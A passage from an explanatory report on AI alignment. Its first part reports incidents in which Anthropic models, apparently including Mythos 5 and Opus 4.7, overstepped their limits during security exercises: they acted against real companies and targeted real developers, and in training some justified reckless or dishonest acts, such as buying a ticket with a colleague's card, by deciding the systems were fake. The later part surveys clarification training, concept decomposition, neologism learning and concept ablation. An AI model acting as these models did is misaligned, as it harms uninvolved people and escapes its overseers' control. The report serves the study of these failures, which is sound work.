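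The replays fit that account. Opus 4.7 took some action against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays and 67% of those in which researchers added an official record of a business several years old. When a banner on the company's system forbade access, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading data. An explicit prohibition from the test's operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 misunderstood what it was allowed to do, and acted differently when it was corrected. But in replays of the key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of its reasoning.

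The research model tried harder to find out where it was. After its target shut down, it wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning while testing whether the internet was real. It took 31% of the evidence as a sign of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece took 66% that way. The research model reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of replays. Unlike Mythos 5, it always admitted at least some bias when asked.

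In July, this model's decision to stop had been the main reason for optimism. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance were the same and independent for every further ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance that the model had stopped. But if a model that carries on once tends to keep carrying on, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

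The research model was willing to give up if it had a way to do so. When it first discovered that its target was gone, it had no such option, and it stayed in an exercise it couldn't complete and looked for another target. Researchers replayed the exercise from that point with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it always quit within four turns. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit but could not. These two cases come closest to the July diagnosis, since a working exit would probably have prevented much of the harm, though neither model gave enough thought to whose machines it was entering.

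### A possible origin in training

The models may have learned in training to assume that nothing is real. Many of the websites and applications in Anthropic's training tasks are imitations, so a model that concluded it was in a simulation would usually have been right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the site was fake. It once used this justification for buying a ticket with a colleague's card. Some of the tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable.

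The models in these episodes may have learned either that an action is harmless when it affects nothing real, or that they can treat their surroundings as simulated whenever they get stuck on a task. Only a task with real consequences would show which they had learned. But Anthropic did not find that training had rewarded the habit of assuming a simulation. That habit became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause of the biased reasoning.

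Anthropic found that leaving impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training probably made matters worse. It had trained two versions of the model. One practised on some tasks that had become impossible, and was rewarded on those only for accepting failure. The other did not, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, partly because it suspected that the impossible tasks made models lazy, and now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training from a shared midpoint with a wider set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

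### Checks from outside Anthropic

Both assessments are Anthropic's own, of its own products. The company published the Mythos 5 record so that others could analyse it, and it agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate all four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published that investigation by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give METR's view of a different document, based solely on Anthropic's internal report. METR's November study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

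The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise but turned on internet access deliberately, so an accidental connection cannot explain what the model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. In reasoning quoted by iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model concluded that the software-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but it apparently still thought the developers it was targeting were part of the scenario. This mistaken assumption was different from the earlier one, but it also allowed the model to continue.

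The people running the tests share the blame. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents at several organisations had different causes, but that nobody had been monitoring the agents in any of them. Someone monitoring Mythos 5 could have stopped its run long before the package went public, whether or not it had misunderstood its task.

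Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Anthropic recorded at least one severely harmful action in 82% of Mythos 5's runs, 31% of Claude Opus 5's and 33% of Claude Mythos 5.1's. An automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. In every harmful run, the model had described something as fake, and the models that claimed to be in a simulation were right this time. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors, much as it did at AISI.

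According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Under either explanation, models would behave well in a simulated exercise, so more such exercises won't settle the disagreement unless the models can't tell they are in one.

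## What helps developers and models come to share a concept?

In replays of one security test, Anthropic could often stop Claude Mythos 5 with a message stating which systems were in scope, but it knew to write that message only because the incidents had already happened. Other remedies also require developers to anticipate problems, since automatic prompt rewriting starts from a list of requirements and an inoculation prompt has to name the unwanted trait. Training a model on reasons requires less foresight, though the model can learn a reason and still misapply it. Other approaches try to bring people's and models' concepts closer together, either during use or during training.

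### Training a model to ask

The travel assistant would have found out about the baby if it had asked, "Is anyone travelling with you?" Models seldom ask such questions, partly because developers usually reward each reply on its own. A finished booking then looks better than a question, even if the traveller has to change the booking later.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for how the rest of the conversation goes. A second language model plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see. The training program simulates the next few turns after each candidate reply and calculates the average of

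reward = task success − length penalty + engagement

The length penalty rises with the amount of text the user has to read and write, and another language model scores engagement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good booking scores 1, a bad one scores 0 and asking a question subtracts 0.05. If 10% of travellers have a need that the assistant can discover only by asking, booking at once scores 0.90 on average and asking first scores 0.95. If only 2% have such a need, booking at once scores 0.98, which is better than the 0.95 for asking first. The assistant should ask when the answer is likely enough to change the booking. Asking more often would be justified if the score for stranding a baby were lower than the score for an ordinary bad booking.

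In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked what the user wanted. The original model's reply scored higher on a reward for immediate helpfulness because it looked more complete, but the question scored much higher on a reward that took the next two turns into account.

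The training improved results somewhat. With simulated users, the best version solved 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions. On programming tasks, the pass rate rose from 11% to 13%. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4%. Prompting the model to ask questions was less efficient because it often asked unnecessary ones. Participants in the study had to take at least eight turns, so it doesn't show how people react to questions when they want a quick answer.

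The trained model also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. Wu and colleagues took a version trained on programming and tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.84% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.26% for the original model. But it answered only 72.32% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.40%. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask, the trained model does better than the original only when at least a third of the questions are ambiguous. At a travel firm where most requests are routine, it might annoy more employees than it helped.

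More recent research tries to separate deciding whether to ask from choosing what to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table contains figures for both 2018 and 2019. Its method uses one reward to teach the model when to ask and another to grade how well each question recovers the missing fact. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes an earlier method that scores possible questions by the accuracy of the final answer, so the model learns to ask only when necessary.

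*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely mentioned the ambiguity when asked to answer. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This matters for the travel assistant, which works from the firm's documents and may have plenty of information about fares but not about who is travelling.

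Training with simulated users can also reproduce the developer's blind spot. If none of the simulated travellers brings a baby or anyone else, asking who else is coming never improves a booking, so the length penalty trains the assistant not to ask.

### Taking a word apart

A model can ask a sensible question and still misunderstand the answer, because the model and the person answering may use the same word for different concepts. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a poster for a science camp. The client wants it to appeal more to a five-year-old and imagines less text and bolder shapes. The model produces bright colours, rounded letters and cartoons, and the client finds the result "too childish".

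A client's complaint about a children's poster could be about the colours, the lettering, the imagery, the amount of text or the whole idea of what a children's poster is. Even if each of these is either right or wrong, there are 31 combinations in which at least one is wrong. A model told to make the poster "less childish" might tone down the colours, which the client liked, and leave all the text in place.

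Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the two sides work on the interpretation before changing the poster again. They break a concept into the attributes that matter, the value each should have and their relative importance. They also include the relations between attributes, any fixed constraints and the broader picture that holds everything together. The model shows its current interpretation in these terms, and the client corrects it. With a few details filled in, the disagreement might look like this:

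| Part of the concept | Client | Model | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Bright | Bright | None |
| Imagery | A few bold shapes | Cartoon characters | Change the value |
| Amount of text | Very little | Not considered | Add the attribute |
| Main priority | Readability | Novelty | Change the priority |
| Overall model for the design | Museum display | Birthday invitation | Change the framing |

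The client may not be able to fill in this table at first. The model could show two versions that differ only in their imagery, to find out whether the cartoons are the problem. Or the client could ask the model to imagine a child seeing the poster from across a school hallway. This makes legibility relevant without specifying a type size, and may reveal that the model never considered the amount of text. Once the client knows where they disagree, a direct correction such as "prioritise readability over novelty" is more efficient.

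Correcting one part of the poster can spoil another. Larger letters need more space, and replacing a diagram with bold shapes could make the science wrong. Subramonyam and colleagues therefore recommend previews and reversible changes. The client and the model can stop once their remaining differences no longer matter for the poster, even if they would still disagree about what "childish" means in a film.

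The firm could treat "suitable flight" in the same way. The assistant might list fare, number of stops and arrival time, and rank fare first. A developer who reads this list can see that it leaves out the length of any wait at night, and can add that this matters more than the fare when someone is travelling with a baby.

Discussing the structure of a concept takes effort, and most employees won't want to do it before every trip. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the system could start the discussion itself when it detects conflicting evidence, and reuse successful interpretations later. But stored interpretations would reveal a lot about a person's preferences and circumstances.

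They haven't tested the framework with users. They applied it to problems reported with three earlier systems, but didn't establish that a difference in concepts had caused those problems. They also warn that the interpretation a model displays may not match its internal processing. For example, an assistant could list "length of wait at night" as its top priority and still book by fare. The developer can check by changing one entry at a time and seeing whether the bookings change accordingly.

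### Giving a concept a new word

Breaking "childish" into parts works only if ordinary language has words for those parts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *Position* that existing words are not enough for understanding AI because people and machines have different concepts. They propose inventing words (neologisms) for human concepts that a model should learn or for machine concepts that people need to understand. A useful word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something precise.

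Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way for developers and models to share a concept, using Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before its first layer. The researchers added one new token to the vocabulary and gave it the embedding of an unrelated, neutral word. They then ended ordinary questions with a request for a particular kind of answer, such as "Give me a ~short answer", with the new token in place of "~short".

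For each behaviour they wanted to teach a model, researchers made 2,100 training examples from 700 questions. Each example paired a response that showed the behaviour with one of the model's usual responses. Training made the responses that showed the behaviour more probable by adjusting only the embedding of a new word. All the model's other weights stayed fixed, so its behaviour without that word didn't change.

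Next, the researchers asked Gemma what the new word meant. Nobody had trained it on a definition, but it could often give one. They put twelve questions about the word to Gemma, and a stronger model condensed the replies into a single instruction. Finally, they tested the description by using it in place of the new word and measuring

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (training score − original score)

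Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, bringing the average to about two sentences. The table gives this percentage for all seven behaviours.

| Behaviour | New word | Gemma's description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
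| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

Hewitt and colleagues test a model's descriptions of its own concepts because, as they acknowledge, those descriptions may be plausible inventions. They found one clear failure, in which the new word made Gemma use "like" as often as the training examples did, but Gemma's description of the word closed only 32% of the gap. A developer who relied on that description would have had a poor idea of what the word did.

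However, a description can pass the test without being faithful. In the description of the word for wrong answers, the advice was to use random words, misspell things and refuse to engage. Following this advice produces wrong answers, but so would confidently giving the wrong capital of France. The test measured only how wrong the answers were, so it couldn't distinguish these two ideas of a wrong answer.

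Some descriptions worked even though they made little sense to people. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that asking Gemma for a single sentence didn't produce the same terse tone.

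A new word can be most useful when nobody can describe the concept well. Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples worked better, at 92% compared with 74%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than Gemma, did quite well with just ten examples of a concept in its prompt, so teaching it a new word may often be unnecessary.

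A more basic weakness is that the new word gets its meaning from examples. If the travel developer taught the assistant a word for "good trip" using the London bookings, the word could end up meaning "direct flight". The description might expose the mistake before anyone used the word, if it mentioned nonstop flights and left out comfort. But a description that called the trips "convenient" would fit both concepts, and the developer would still need to test the word on a direct flight at four in the morning.

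### Training on people's judgements of similarity

Developers can also change how a model groups things in general, without choosing a particular word. People see a car and an aeroplane as alike because both are large vehicles made mainly of metal, but an image model that can tell hundreds of cars apart may miss the similarity. Asked to pick the odd one out from a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish, but many image models pick the cat because they rely more on background and texture (Lampinen and Greff, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, 2025).

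Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people to bring an image model closer to human judgments. The choices covered only 1,854 images, and training a large model directly on so few would make it memorise them and lose some of its earlier abilities. The researchers therefore trained only a small addition to an existing model to imitate the choices. The resulting "teacher" agreed with people 61.7% of the time, close to the estimated limit of 66.67%, which is below 100% because people disagree with one another.

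The teacher then judged 10 million sets of three pictures from a collection of over a million. Most sets contained two pictures from one broad group and one from another. The researchers trained other image models, the "students", to match its judgements. They calculated the probability that two pictures are the most similar pair as

P(*i*, *j*) = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ)]

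where *S* is the similarity between two pictures' representations. (A further setting controls how sharply the probabilities differ.) Suppose a student gives fox and starfish a similarity of 2, fox and cat 1, and cat and starfish 0. It then has a 67% probability of choosing the cat as the odd one out and a 24% probability of choosing the starfish. If the teacher's similarities for the first two pairs are the other way round, training moves the student's fox closer to the cat and away from the starfish. Using probabilities also preserves some information about which choices people find difficult.

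The gains were largest for broad categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of judgements from 473 people. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the original models matched the majority's choice between 36% and 57% of the time, and the trained models matched it between 66% and 69% of the time. Guessing would match it 33% of the time. The trained models were also more uncertain about the choices that took people longer.

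The new representations also helped with other tasks. When the researchers gave models one labelled picture of each category and tested them on new pictures, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photographs chosen because they mislead image models, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The researchers ran these tests by training a simple classifier on the representations, so the gains show that useful distinctions became easier to extract, but not that a model making its own decisions would use them.

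Individual people agreed with the majority on broad categories about 62% of the time, and the trained models did so more often. This can happen when people disagree with each other. If 60% of people choose the starfish and 40% the cat, a randomly chosen person has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority, while a model that always chooses the starfish agrees every time. The model has learned a typical person's concept, so it may match the judgments of someone with a less common concept worse than it did before training.

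It also matters who made the judgements. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports that the original judgements came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Those who gave their age were about 37 on average. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* notes that the objects represent the vocabulary of American English. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that concepts may vary between people and cultures, and that human judgements contain mistakes a developer may not want to copy.

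Their method doesn't account for context either. Someone loading a taxi would judge a pushchair and a suitcase to be similar, but someone choosing a present for a new parent would not. The experiments used pictures, and the researchers only suggest that a similar method might help language models. A travel firm that tried it on itineraries would have to decide whose judgements to collect. If it asked everyone in the London office, where people flew alone, the training would reinforce the assistant's tendency to treat a long wait at night as a minor inconvenience.

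### Blocking a concept during training

When a developer knows which concept a model should not rely on, they can use concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025. This method removes the concept's direction from the model's activity during fine-tuning, using the same calculation as tests of whether a model relies on a direction. The model can't use that direction to get the training examples right, so it has to learn to get them right another way.

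In the simple model that judged trips by comfort and directness, for example, the score was *u* × comfort + *v* × 3 × directness, with both weights starting at zero. If the developer removes directness from the activity during training, the second term is zero for every itinerary. Changing *v* then has no effect on the score, so training leaves it at zero and raises only *u*. When the developer stops removing directness after training, the model judges trips by comfort alone. In a large network, later layers may already respond to directness because of pre-training, so the model might still judge trips partly by directness.

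The developer has to know the direction before training starts. The training loss doesn't provide it, since both concepts fit the examples. The developer can find it by training a probe on direct and indirect itineraries, or by looking through the features of a sparse autoencoder and deciding which ones the model shouldn't use. Both methods require a person to recognise that directness is a possible shortcut and differs from what the reviewers valued.

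A developer who has recognised the shortcut could often just add examples where it gives the wrong answer, as researchers did by moving the coin in some of the game's levels. Removing a direction may be useful when such examples are scarce or expensive to label. The firm's records already show which flights are direct, so it can build the probe without asking anyone to judge uncomfortable direct flights or pleasant indirect ones.

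Removing one direction may not be enough, because a model might represent directness in several ways, as Ying and colleagues found for truth. Fine-tuning could also create a new representation of it. Even if the model had no representation of directness, it could learn to prefer short journeys or a particular airline, if that also matched the London bookings.

The unwanted concept, directness, may also overlap with the wanted one, comfort, because direct flights are more comfortable on average. If the directions for the two concepts have a similarity of 0.6, removing directness leaves the comfort direction at 80% of its length. At a similarity of 0.95, only about 31% remains, and the model may have little left to learn comfort from. The developer should therefore test whether the fine-tuned assistant can still recognise a comfortable trip.

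Developers need to identify the concept first, which is hardest for side effects that nobody expects, such as the nineteenth-century beliefs a model picked up from old bird names.
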